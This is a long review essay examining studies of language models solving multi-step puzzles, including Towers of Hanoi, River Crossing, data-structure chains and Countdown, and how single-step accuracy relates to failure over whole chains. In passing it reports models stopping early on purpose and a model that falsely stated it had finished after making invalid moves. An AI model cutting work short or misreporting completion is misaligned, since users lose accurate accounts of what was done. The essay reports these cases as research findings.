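*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment mostly written by Claude Opus, argued that Apple's results came largely from the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. Some models also stopped early on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen conceded, however, that most models collapsed before nine disks, well below the limit.

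Early stopping cannot explain illegal moves either. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off. The model was correct up to move 22, then placed disk 5 on the smaller disk 3, made 40 more invalid moves and ended its output with a statement that it had finished. In Apple's tests, too, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

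Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. So the models can produce a method that works. But a computer then executes the program, and the program is so well known that a model may have memorized it. This result agrees with Apple's test with the supplied procedure, since in both cases the models had a method but lacked something else.

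The objection about River Crossing was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Apple had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that these puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version, along with all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also tested whether random sampling could explain the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. The model then failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the most likely token can also be wrong, and such errors accumulate too.

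The remaining River Crossing results are harder to explain by an accumulation of rare slips than any of the Hanoi results. With three pairs, the solution has only 11 moves, but the models mostly failed, and the first mistake came as early as move 4. If they had made each move correctly 99% of the time, they would have solved the puzzle about 90% of the time, so rare slips clearly don't explain the failures. The models may have been unable to choose a good move, or only unable to check the safety rule reliably. Shojaee and colleagues did not test the moves one at a time, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. They suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

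*LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a move from working out the position that results from it. In the Towers of Hanoi, most of o4-mini's errors came from choosing the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, most came from updating the position incorrectly, often while copying long rows of same-coloured checkers. The model therefore fails in different ways on the two puzzles for which Apple supplied a procedure, and a low score on either could come from choosing moves badly or from updating the position badly.

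### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, treated the same puzzle as a problem of reliability alone. They used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves, and made at least three separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each call contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call.

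At an error rate of one in a thousand, which is roughly what they observed for this model's shorter answers, a million steps in a row would almost certainly contain a mistake. So for each move they sampled answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. If the right answer has a probability *p* above one half and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

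and all *T* moves are right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−T)

For *p* = 0.999 and this puzzle, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of success, a lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

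Voting only works if different samples seldom make the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step failed both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. They discarded very long or badly formatted answers because these were more often wrong, and this reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If a wrong answer had been the most likely one at even one step, more votes would have made the mistake more certain.

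*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also samples individual steps repeatedly, to make the arithmetic reliable in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls that computes an MD5 checksum (a short code derived from a file). Majority voting on the running total helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma3-12B. Each of their votes came from a model that had the whole conversation in its context, and voting cannot help on turns where the conversation makes a wrong answer the most likely one. This may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

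The million-step result shows that accumulating errors can be overcome without a better model if someone can divide the task into small steps. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can manage a long chain, because the prompt supplied the strategy and a program connected the steps. The model only had to apply a known rule to a position it could see. Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish *execution* from *insight* (coming up with ideas and plans) and say they tested only execution.

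Their measurements allow a rough comparison with Apple's. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, and o3-mini had the lowest rate of the commercial models they tested. At one error in a thousand moves, a model would make a mistake in the first 100 moves less than 10% of the time. Yet on the ten-disk puzzle in Apple's study, the models, including o3-mini, typically made their first mistake within about the first 100 moves. The same kind of move seems to be much less reliable inside one long answer than in a separate call. However, the two studies used different prompts and strategies, and in Apple's the model didn't receive the current position before each move.

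### Comparing chains with their parts

A proper test of premise 3 would use one model and one set of prompts and compare the model's success rate on whole chains with p^T.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking the Residual* that no benchmark should claim to have found a "long-horizon failure" without comparing the model's actual success rate with the rate predicted from single steps. They call the logarithm of predicted over actual success the *horizon residual*. If single steps predict 37% and the model achieves 10%, the residual is ln 3.7, or about 1.3. It is zero if the model does as well as predicted and negative if it does better. The prediction has to come from short stages that match those in the long task.

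The comparison requires a very precise value of *p*. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in a thousand single steps. Its true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which would give success rates of 61% and 16% over 100 steps. An observed success rate of 25% would therefore not be evidence of excess failure, even though the expected rate under the best estimate of *p* is 37%. Longer chains require even more single-step trials.

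Errors that are not independent can also hide a failure of composition. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of the problems and has a step accuracy of 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, which predicts that it will solve 37% of 100-step problems, but it would solve about 57%. A failure of composition could lower that figure by 20 points, and the test would miss it because the result would match the prediction. Testers can reduce this risk by calculating a separate prediction for each problem and then averaging the predictions.

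In *CodeWalk* (2026), accuracy on long chains was far higher than multiplying single-stage accuracies would predict. Its problems join several pieces of code into a pipeline, and the model must work out how the total running time grows with the size of the input. GPT-5.6 Sol got 68.8% right with one stage and 35.0% with ten, whereas ten independent stages at 68.8% would give about 2%. The difference is perhaps because the slowest stage largely determines the answer, so mistakes about the other stages often don't matter. Measured against the 2% prediction, the decline from 68.8% to 35.0% is no evidence of excess failure on long chains.

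The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, whereas multiplying the one-stage rate by itself predicts about 29%. This is an excess failure, but almost all of the failed attempts ran out of time before giving an answer. Peng and colleagues stress that the residual shows that a long task differs from the prediction but does not identify the cause.

### When later steps are harder

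The most serious weakness of the test is that later steps can receive harder inputs, so *p* may not be constant. The same problem underlies the bound of He and colleagues. In *CodeWalk*, a stage's running time grows as n log n when the stage comes first, but as n² log n if the stage before it turns *n* items into n². In the running-total task, the first turn adds a number to zero, while after 100 turns the total usually has three digits.

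The remedy is to measure accuracy separately at each position in the chain, on the inputs that actually occur there. For the running total, the tester would open a new conversation, give the model the correct total after, say, 40 turns, and ask it to look up and add the next number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the accuracies at each position, the prediction becomes

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

This requires knowing the correct intermediate results, which are known in the Towers of Hanoi and most artificial tasks but seldom in realistic ones. It also assumes that a correct chain passes through predictable states. When several routes lead to the answer, the tester has to take the inputs from the model's successful attempts, and those inputs may be easier than the ones in its failed attempts.

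If chains still fail more often than this product predicts, the excess comes from something the chain adds to the separate steps, not from harder inputs. It could be the amount of text, whose effect Sinha and colleagues measured with their error-free histories, or the need to choose the next step and bring the right earlier result to it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

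## Switching steps, carrying results forward and merging branches

A chain of ten insertions into a list is as long as a chain of ten mixed insertions and deletions, but the mixed chain also requires the model to switch between operations. A problem that splits into parts adds a different demand, because the model has to keep the result of one part while it works on the next. He et al. built problems that add these demands one at a time and compared how well training on single operations and training on whole sequences prepared a model for each.

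### Problems as graphs of steps

They describe a problem by its *dependency graph*. Each node is one use of a primitive, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first node's output is part of the second node's input. The arrows never form a loop, and one final node produces the answer. A node can also take information directly from the problem statement, such as which number to insert.

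Their worked example builds a binary search tree, a structure in which every number to the left of a given number is smaller and every number to its right is larger. Inserting a number means starting at the top and moving left or right at each existing number until reaching an empty place. The problem lists five operations, starting from an empty tree.

| Step | Operation | Tree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
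| 1 | insert 5 | 5 alone |
| 2 | insert 2 | 5, with 2 on its left |
| 3 | insert 8 | 5, with 2 on its left and 8 on its right |
| 4 | delete 2 | 5, with 8 on its right |
| 5 | insert 3 | 5, with 3 on its left and 8 on its right |

The graph is five nodes in a row, and each arrow carries the whole tree. At step 4 the model has to delete 2 from the tree that contains 5, 2 and 8. A tester could also pose the same operation on the same tree as a separate problem. He and colleagues call the operations available at a given point, together with their inputs, the *decision context*. Their theory links single steps to chains through the contexts that occur in both.

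A step is wrong if the model returns the wrong tree or performs an operation before its turn. Inserting 3 before deleting 2 is therefore a mistake, even though the final tree would be the same here, because 3 would go below 2 and move up into its place after the deletion.

### Three levels of composition

A Level I problem repeats one primitive, such as insertion, so the model only has to stay correct for many steps. A Level II problem mixes several primitives in one chain. This adds difficulty where the operation changes, because a deletion, for example, must work on whatever the earlier insertions produced. At both levels only one operation is available at a time, so there is only one correct order.

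Level III problems branch when several later steps use the same result, and merge when one step needs several earlier results. A model writes one step at a time, so it has to put the branches in some order, and more than one order may be valid. At a merge, it needs the most recent result as well as others it may have written much earlier.

The Level III task is to build a *segment tree*, which splits a list of numbers in half repeatedly until each piece is a single number. For each piece, the model records four quantities: the sum, the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers starting at the left end, the largest for any run ending at the right end, and the largest for any run. For the list 4, −6, 5, 1, the left half (4, −6) has the values −2, 4, −2 and 4. The right half (5, 1) has 6 for all four.

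To find the largest run in the whole list, the model compares three candidates. The best run within the left half is 4, and the best within the right half is 6. The best run across the middle joins the best run ending at the left half's right edge to the best run starting at the right half's left edge, which gives −2 + 6 = 4. The answer is 6. The model worked through the entire right half between writing down the left half's numbers and making this comparison.

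### Training on operations and training on sequences

The Level I and Level II tasks come from DSR-Bench, a benchmark of data-structure problems that He, Li and colleagues introduced in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025). They cover arrays, binary search trees, heaps (trees that keep the smallest number at the top), hashmaps (which put key-value pairs into buckets) and counting Bloom filters (which record a set of items as a row of counters). Their difficulty varies widely. In the benchmark's own tests, Qwen3-8B scored 99% on arrays, 52% on search trees and 1% on hashmaps.

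The main model in the training experiment was a smaller relative, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One copy received RL on single operations and another on sequences. Each copy was trained for 30 updates, with 128 problems per update and five attempts per problem, scored only on the final answer. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. For a single operation, length is the number of elements in the structure. For a sequence, it is also the number of operations, so a sequence of length 10 applies ten operations to a structure that starts with ten elements.

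Training on single insertions and training on sequences of insertions both made the model better at single insertions. Training on sequences also made it better at sequences, but training on single insertions helped only marginally with them. In every version of the model, accuracy fell much faster with length on sequences than on single insertions.

The gap on sequences widened when they mixed insertions with deletions, because training on single operations helped little or not at all on these mixed sequences. The two copies performed about equally well on single operations. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which He and colleagues tested only on mixed sequences, showed the same asymmetry. Kong and colleagues also found it in a model they trained on string functions. The model reached 42.6% on longer, unseen chains after RL on chains and 14.8% after RL on single functions.

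He and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of switches between insertion and deletion. The accuracy of the copy trained on single operations stayed close to the original model's as the number of switches rose, so they infer that it had not learned to make the transitions. However, the number of switches is an imperfect measure of this, because sequences with more switches also tend to be longer and, since each operation was an insertion with probability 0.7, to contain more deletions. A cleaner test would keep the operations the same and change only their order. For example, five insertions and five deletions involve one switch if all the insertions come first and nine if the two types alternate.

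Segment trees provide the clearest case of a model that can perform single operations but cannot combine them. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the single operations. Yet the copy trained on those operations was hardly better than the original model at building whole trees, and its accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply.

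He and colleagues conclude that coordinating branches is a greater obstacle than length or switching alone. It is less clear that merging is the reason, because a segment tree is also a much longer problem. If length means the number of elements in the list, a list of 30 produces a tree with 59 nodes, and building it takes 147 uses of the four primitives they define: splitting an interval, making a leaf, merging two summaries and packaging a node. The answer contains 354 numbers, all of which must be right. By contrast, a mixed sequence of length 30 has 30 operations, and its answer for an array is a list of about 42 numbers. The comparison would be fairer if the problems had the same number of primitive steps.

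The merging may also have been easier than the definition suggests. He and colleagues say their random integers range from 0 to 100. If this applies to the segment trees too, no number is negative, so the best run is always the whole piece and all four recorded quantities are equal. The model could then have merged two pieces by adding their sums, and its failures would more likely reflect difficulty keeping track of intervals and earlier results than difficulty with the arithmetic of the merge.

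### How fair the comparison is

Both copies received the same number of updates, but the copy trained on sequences performed several times as many operations as the other, because each training sequence contains five to ten. Some of its advantage could come from this extra practice.

Extra practice on single operations could not have helped much with segment trees, because the model already performed those operations almost perfectly. This kind of RL compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it, so the model learns nothing when all five are right. The copy trained on single operations had therefore received very little effective training at Level III. Its failure on whole trees supports the claim that the model did not need better single steps, but it is weak evidence about how the two kinds of training compare when the model can learn from both. A comparison on the harder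 structures, such as hashmaps, with equal numbers of operations would be more informative.

He and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on mixed sequences. They wrote templates for each insertion and deletion, and a program filled in the numbers to produce worked solutions. A model trained on these solutions did well at the lengths it had seen but much worse on longer problems, where the model trained with RL did better. This comparison covers only one kind of fine-tuning data. The array solutions, for instance, describe each operation in a fixed phrase and then state the updated list, whereas a model trained with RL writes its own reasoning and may check or correct it. Yao and colleagues found something similar with program-generated solutions.

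The gains from training on sequences carried over reasonably well when the inputs changed but the operations stayed the same. He et al. varied how lopsided the search trees were and how dense the graphs were that the model had to construct by joining numbers whose difference exceeded a threshold. The trained model beat the original in every condition, but its gains were smaller on lopsided trees and sparse graphs. Lopsided trees are deeper, so finding the right place in them takes more comparisons.

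Gains were modest when a task required an operation that the training had not included. Training on ordinary search trees helped the model only slightly on k-d trees, which store points in several dimensions and require the model to split a set of points along one of them. Training directly on k-d trees helped much more. Gains were also small when the problem was a story about patients booking appointments, which the model first had to translate into a search tree. Practice in composing primitives does not teach a missing one, as one would expect if composing primitives and performing them are separate abilities.

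### From single-step error to chain failure

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a chain can fail, given the error rate on single steps. Let *T* be the number of steps in the chain and ε the average error rate on single-step problems. For each situation *c* (a decision context), let *q*(*c*) be its share of the single-step problems and *e*(*c*) the model's error rate in it. The derivation has four steps.

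1. A chain without a wrong step gives the right answer, so every failed chain contains a first mistake. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all *T* steps, of the probability that the first mistake happens at that step.
2. The probability of a first mistake at a given step is at most the error rate at that step among chains that have been correct so far. This rate is the average of *e*(*c*) over the situations that occur there, weighted by how often each occurs.
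3. Adding up these weights over all the steps gives each situation a total, *n*(*c*), which is roughly the number of times that a correct chain meets it. The probability of failure is at most the sum of *n*(*c*) × *e*(*c*) over all situations.
4. The single-step error ε is the sum of *q*(*c*) × *e*(*c*), which contains the same error rates with different weights. Let *C*, the *coverage factor*, be the largest value of *n*(*c*)/*q*(*c*). Then *n*(*c*) is never more than *C* × *q*(*c*), and replacing one with the other gives

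P(failure) ≤ C × ε

The coverage factor *C* is never smaller than *T*, as long as the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. A chain contains *T* situations, so the values of *n*(*c*) add up to *T*, while the shares *q*(*c*) add up to 1. Since *n*(*c*) ≤ *C* × *q*(*c*), summing over all situations gives *T* ≤ *C*. *C* equals *T* only if the single-step problems contain each situation in the same proportion as the chains do. Even then, the bound is weak for long chains. At 30 steps, the bound exceeds 100% when the single-step error rate is above 3.3%, so it no longer rules anything out.

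An invented example shows how much a mismatch between single-step training and longer chains can matter. Deleting a number from a search tree is harder when the number has others below it on both sides, because the model has to choose a replacement that keeps the tree in order. Suppose such deletions are rare in single-step training but every ten-step chain contains two, and treat all other operations as one ordinary situation.

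| | Ordinary operation | Hard deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single-step problems, q | 99% | 1% |
| Occurrences in a ten-step chain, n | 8 | 2 |
| Model's error rate, e | 0.1% | 20% |
| Ratio n/q | 8.1 | 200 |

The average single-step error is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing a ten-step chain is 0.999⁸ × 0.8², or about 63%, so about 37% of chains fail. Compounding the average error over ten steps would give a failure rate of only about 3%. The coverage factor is 200, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 200 × 0.3%, or about 60%, which is above the true rate of 37%.

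Now suppose the tester changes the single-step problems so that a fifth of them are hard deletions, as in the chains. The model is the same, but its measured single-step error rises to about 4.1%, because the original test had too few hard deletions to reveal the model's weakness on them. The coverage factor falls to 10, the smallest value possible, and the bound falls to 41%.

He and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be improved in general. Their example is a model that inserts the numbers 1 to *T* into an empty list in order and gets every insertion right except the last. If the single-step test contains each of these insertions equally often, the model's error rate on the test is 1/*T*, but it fails the full chain every time. With 100 steps, this model would have 99% accuracy on single steps and 0% on the chain.

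### What the bound leaves out

The derivation assumes that a model's error rate in a given situation is the same whether the situation occurs alone or in the middle of a chain. He and colleagues call this assumption *context invariance* and acknowledge that it makes the guarantee optimistic. The assumption excludes the effects of text length and earlier errors that Sinha and colleagues measured.

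If the assumption holds, the product of the accuracies at each position exactly predicts the success rate of a Level I or Level II chain, so no excess failure remains to support the claim that composition is the bottleneck. Under the theory, these chains are hard because errors accumulate and inputs are unfamiliar, which are the rival explanations for premise 3. The experiments are compatible with this account, but also with a model that handles every input well in isolation and still fails to track its position in a sequence.

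Training the model on single operations, with inputs taken from the middle of correct sequences, would help decide between these accounts. If the model then handled sequences well, the problem was unfamiliar inputs. If it still failed despite high single-step accuracy on those inputs, the sequence itself must add some difficulty.

The inputs in the actual experiment differed at least in size. The last of ten insertions into a ten-element array is into an array of 19, but the training on single operations stopped at ten elements. Because that training included no arrays of 11 or more elements, the coverage factor has no finite value and the bound does not strictly apply. However, size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because as structures grew to 30 elements, the model's accuracy declined much less on single insertions than on sequences.

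### When several steps are ready at once

Branching creates a problem that more varied single-step training cannot solve. After the first split of a list, both halves are ready for the next operation, and the model may start with either. A single-step problem, by definition, consists of one operation on one input, so no single-step training set contains situations in which several operations are available.

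The single-step error ε then doesn't measure what the model does in these situations. A model could perform every operation perfectly when someone names it and supplies the input, but still try to merge two halves before it has finished the second. Merges also have a coverage problem. A tester can pose a merge as a single step by supplying two summaries, but if those summaries always come from short lists, the ones that arise late in a large tree may be rare in training.

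Models may still succeed without this guarantee. Either half is a valid place to start, so a model that always takes the left half first never has to choose between them, and a few examples of whole trees might be enough to teach it this order. The proof establishes only that single-step accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned such a fixed order.

Evidence also suggests that models keep some record of branching structure as they reason. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to read a problem's dependency graph from language models' activations. The classifiers could recover how deep each intermediate conclusion lay in the graph and which conclusions were directly connected, and did so better with larger models. Pushing the activations towards the correct graph corrected some wrong answers. So models may fail some branching problems because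 their internal record of the dependencies is faulty, even though they can perform the operations.

### From sequences back to single steps

Transfer from sequences to single operations seems less surprising, because a model that practises sequences also practises the operations in them. He and colleagues make a narrower formal argument that uses only the first step. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 10% of its sequences can get the first step wrong at most 10% of the time. This bound does not depend on the number of steps, because no errors accumulate before the first step.

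This result holds only if the sequence has a single starting operation, so that its first step looks like a single-step problem, and if the first mistake makes the final answer wrong. The second condition does not always hold. If a model inserts the wrong number into an array and a later operation deletes that position, the final array is still correct. A model that writes out its reasoning may also notice a mistake and go back to correct it.

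Extending the result to a separate single-step test again requires context invariance, and every situation in the test must be able to begin a sequence. A new coverage factor compares the test with the first steps of the sequences. Suppose deletions make up half of the test problems and 30% of first steps, with only one other situation possible. The factor is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, so a model that fails 10% of its sequences has an error rate of at most 17% on the test.

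These conditions leave much of the observed transfer unexplained. The bound allows a model that fails 80% of long sequences to fail 80% of single operations too, yet training on sequences largely preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. Building a segment tree always starts with a split, so at Level III the argument guarantees nothing about the other three primitives. Sequences contain practice at every operation, which probably explains more of the result than the theorem does.

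### From data structures to tool calls

He and colleagues recommend that developers who use RL to train models for practical work favour multi-step problems with checkable answers over isolated drills. Other experiments suggest that drills are still useful. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that models that had first learned single skills through supervised fine-tuning needed less than a tenth of the available composed data to learn to combine them. Training on multi-step problems can also fail if the first problems are too hard. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL on chains of three to five sub-problems brought no improvement unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some shorter chains.

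To see whether the asymmetry appears outside data structures, He and colleagues ran a pilot study on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed a single call and another on 300 that needed several, half repeating one function and half using different functions. The test had 100 requests of each of the three types, and an answer counted only if every function name and argument was right. Training on single calls did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked well for both.

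However, the calls in these requests do not depend on each other. In a typical request, the user asks for the weather in several cities, and the model can look up the second city without knowing the first city's weather. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes the dependency graphs of these BFCL tasks as having no arrows, and *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) likewise describes the arguments of parallel calls as independent. The pilot therefore tests none of the three levels under the definitions of He and colleagues, because no call uses the output of another.

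A simpler explanation is that a model trained only on requests for one call learns to stop after one. Some small models make this error even without such training. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model solved 19 of 30 requests for a single call but only one of 30 that needed several calls to the same function. In the other 29 it made the wrong number of calls, almost always one instead of two. If the same thing happened in the pilot, a few examples with several calls might have closed most of the gap without teaching the model to carry results forward. The NESTful benchmark would be a better test because its later calls use the outputs of earlier ones.

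## Longer chains, new arrangements and the need to plan ahead

A model may fail to build a segment tree, the task at the highest of He and colleagues' three levels, because the problem is long or because its steps are arranged in an unfamiliar way. *Length generalisation* means solving problems that need more steps than any seen in training, such as adding six numbers after training only on sums of three. *Compositional generalisation*, when researchers contrast the two, means solving problems of a familiar length that need a new arrangement of known steps, such as A ÷ B + C after training on A × B + C and A ÷ B − C.

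Most experiments change the length of a chain and its arrangement at the same time. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) object that Yuan and colleagues, among others, measure composition by the number of functions in a chain, which is also its length. Park and colleagues used Countdown, an arithmetic game, to vary length and arrangement separately. Gandhi and colleagues studied habits of reasoning in the same game, and Yuan and colleagues used it to test transfer from string functions.

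### From a solution to its pattern

In this version of Countdown, the model has to use each given number exactly once. Park and colleagues count each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as one primitive, so a puzzle with four numbers always takes three steps, however they are arranged.

A solution forms a tree, with a number at the end of each branch and an operation at each fork. In 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3, the addition is at the root because it comes last, and its two branches are 8 and (2 × 9) ÷ 3. Replacing the numbers with letters turns a solution into a pattern. Since people can write the same calculation in several ways, Park and colleagues convert every solution to a standard form, the *canonical pattern*. They drop unnecessary brackets, replace subtraction and division with addition and multiplication where possible, and put the larger part of a sum or product first. The example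 becomes A × B ÷ C + D. There are 18 canonical patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

The usual way of making Countdown puzzles produces far too many additive ones. A program builds a random expression and keeps it if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. Of the possible expressions, 120 reduce to A + B + C + D, but only one reduces to A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The filter worsens the imbalance, because about half of random additions and subtractions give a result in the allowed range, compared with about 5% of multiplications and divisions.

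In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from one existing dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers solved none of the puzzles. A three-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset improved smoothly on average but never became reliable at most of the four-number patterns. An average score on such data therefore mostly measures skill at adding and subtracting. For their own dataset, Park and colleagues chose each pattern first and then drew random numbers for it, until they had 4,000 puzzles for nearly every pattern.

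### More numbers, and patterns left out of training

They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with up to six. All three models did well on the sizes they were trained on, with a pass@32 of at least 0.93 on four numbers. The table gives their results on the larger puzzles.

| Model | Pass@32, five numbers | Average accuracy, five numbers | Pass@32, six numbers | Average accuracy, six numbers |
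|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 3B | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 7B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Before RL, pass@32 on five numbers was between 0.02 and 0.08, so the models clearly generalised to longer problems. A larger model helped only a little. The 7B results slightly overstate its performance because they come from the best point in training. By the end of training, its pass@32 on five numbers had fallen to 0.61.

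With six numbers, failures were also concentrated in certain puzzles. If the 1.5B model had a 10% chance on every puzzle, it would solve about 97% of them at least once in 32 attempts. It solved only 41%, so it must have solved some puzzles fairly often and others almost never, for some reason other than the number of steps.

To test compositional generalisation, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it after one operation. They sampled 1,024 answers from the 1.5B model for each test puzzle, before and after RL. Each pattern had ten test puzzles that required it, so the model had 10,240 chances to use it correctly. The table shows five of the 15 patterns.

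| Pattern left out of training | Uses on any puzzle, before RL | Correct uses where needed, before RL | Uses on any puzzle, after RL | Correct uses where needed, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ÷ B + C | 1,335 | 127 | 5,705 | 5,631 |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | 914 | 24 | 9,897 | 7,159 |
| A − B ÷ C − D | 1,782 | 27 | 12,831 | 5,078 |
| (A + B) ÷ C + D | 1,422 | 27 | 4,468 | 294 |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 29 | 0 | 582 | 21 |

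The original model could already write A ÷ B + C, but fewer than a tenth of its uses were correct answers to puzzles that needed it. After RL on other patterns, nearly all were. So training on puzzles with different solutions taught the model to recognize when a puzzle called for this arrangement.

However, the recovery was very uneven. The model used A ÷ B + C ÷ D correctly in 70% of attempts at puzzles that needed it, but the rate was 3% for (A + B) ÷ C + D and 0.2% for (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D. Many puzzles also have more than one solution, so if removing a pattern only meant leaving out the puzzles built from it, RL may sometimes have rewarded that pattern on a puzzle built from another. This could explain part of the gain, but hardly all of it.

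Another experiment shows that the two kinds of generalisation are connected, because training on more patterns of the same length also helped with longer puzzles. When Park and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on a random half of the patterns, its answers still included more than 95% of all four-number patterns. But its pass@32 on five numbers was 0.52, compared with 0.68 after training on every pattern.

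The choice of which patterns to remove also mattered. None of three training runs succeeded without the patterns that have a single number before a subtraction or division sign and a three-number expression after it. All three runs trained only on four-number puzzles succeeded, but none of those trained only on three-number puzzles did. In the failed runs, the model ended up earning only the small reward for formatting its answer properly. Three runs per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that starting with only the easy arrangements can keep a small model from learning to solve the puzzles.

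### Committing to an operation before writing what follows

Park and colleagues sorted the four-number patterns by how the operation at the root divides the numbers. A *balanced* tree has two numbers on each side, a *left-heavy* tree has three on the left and one on the right, and a *right-heavy* tree has the reverse. Because the standard form puts the larger part of a sum or product first, only patterns with subtraction or division at the root can be right-heavy. For each pattern, they measured *precision*, the share of answers using that pattern that were correct.

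| Operation at the root | Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Balanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Division | Left-heavy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Division | Right-heavy | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Subtraction | Balanced | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

All of these patterns take three operations, so length cannot explain the differences. Balanced trees were the easiest for every model. They are also shallower, because only the last operation depends on earlier results.

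Left-heavy and right-heavy trees have the same depth, so depth can't explain the gap between them. Park and colleagues propose a *lookahead bottleneck* instead. For example, the pattern A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) makes 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The bracket equals 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. A model writing this from left to right starts with "8 ÷", which is a good choice only if the remaining 3, 8 and 3 can make 1/3. The model hasn't yet worked that out on the page. Dividing 8 also seems to lead away from 24. Multiplying 8 by 3 looks far better because it gives 24 immediately, but the remaining 8 and 3 cannot make the 0 or 1 needed to leave that result unchanged.

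A left-heavy solution puts the difficult part first. For example, given 9, 6, 2 and 3 and a target of 2, the model can write (9 − 6 ÷ 2), which equals 6, and then only needs to divide by the remaining 3 to reach 2. The model already has the earlier result when it chooses this final operation.

The explanation fits the smallest model well. But the 3B model did almost equally well on left-heavy and right-heavy division, and the 7B model was slightly better at right-heavy than left-heavy subtraction. The larger models' results also varied a good deal between training runs. The advantage of balanced trees holds more widely than the penalty for right-heavy ones.

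Written reasoning also complicates the explanation. The models could try out calculations before giving a final expression, so they didn't have to find its parts in the order they would write them. A model could compute 8 ÷ 3 first, subtract the result from 3 to get 1/3, and only then assemble the answer.

Park and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the notation. They told a 3B model to write each operation before both of its inputs, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). The model then has to choose the root operation before writing either branch, so left-heavy trees should lose their advantage. The gap mostly disappeared, but by the end of training the 3B model had almost no gap in ordinary notation either, so there was little to remove. The same test on the 1.5B model would be more convincing.

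Supervised fine-tuning reversed the order of difficulty seen under RL. When the 1.5B model learned to imitate correct final expressions, it became fairly precise at right-heavy four-number patterns first and at balanced ones last. The fine-tuned model also did worse overall, with a pass@32 of 0.33 on five numbers, compared with 0.68 after RL. This comparison rests on one training run, and Park and colleagues had to lower their threshold for mastering a pattern from 80% precision to 50% to see any order.

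They take the reversal as evidence that the hierarchy comes from RL and not from the task. They also call the lookahead bottleneck a basic limit of models that write from left to right, but that is hard to defend if the hierarchy comes from RL, because the fine-tuned model also wrote from left to right. More likely, right-heavy solutions are hard to find, and the model has to find them itself in RL, whereas fine-tuning supplies them.

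### Lopsided proofs

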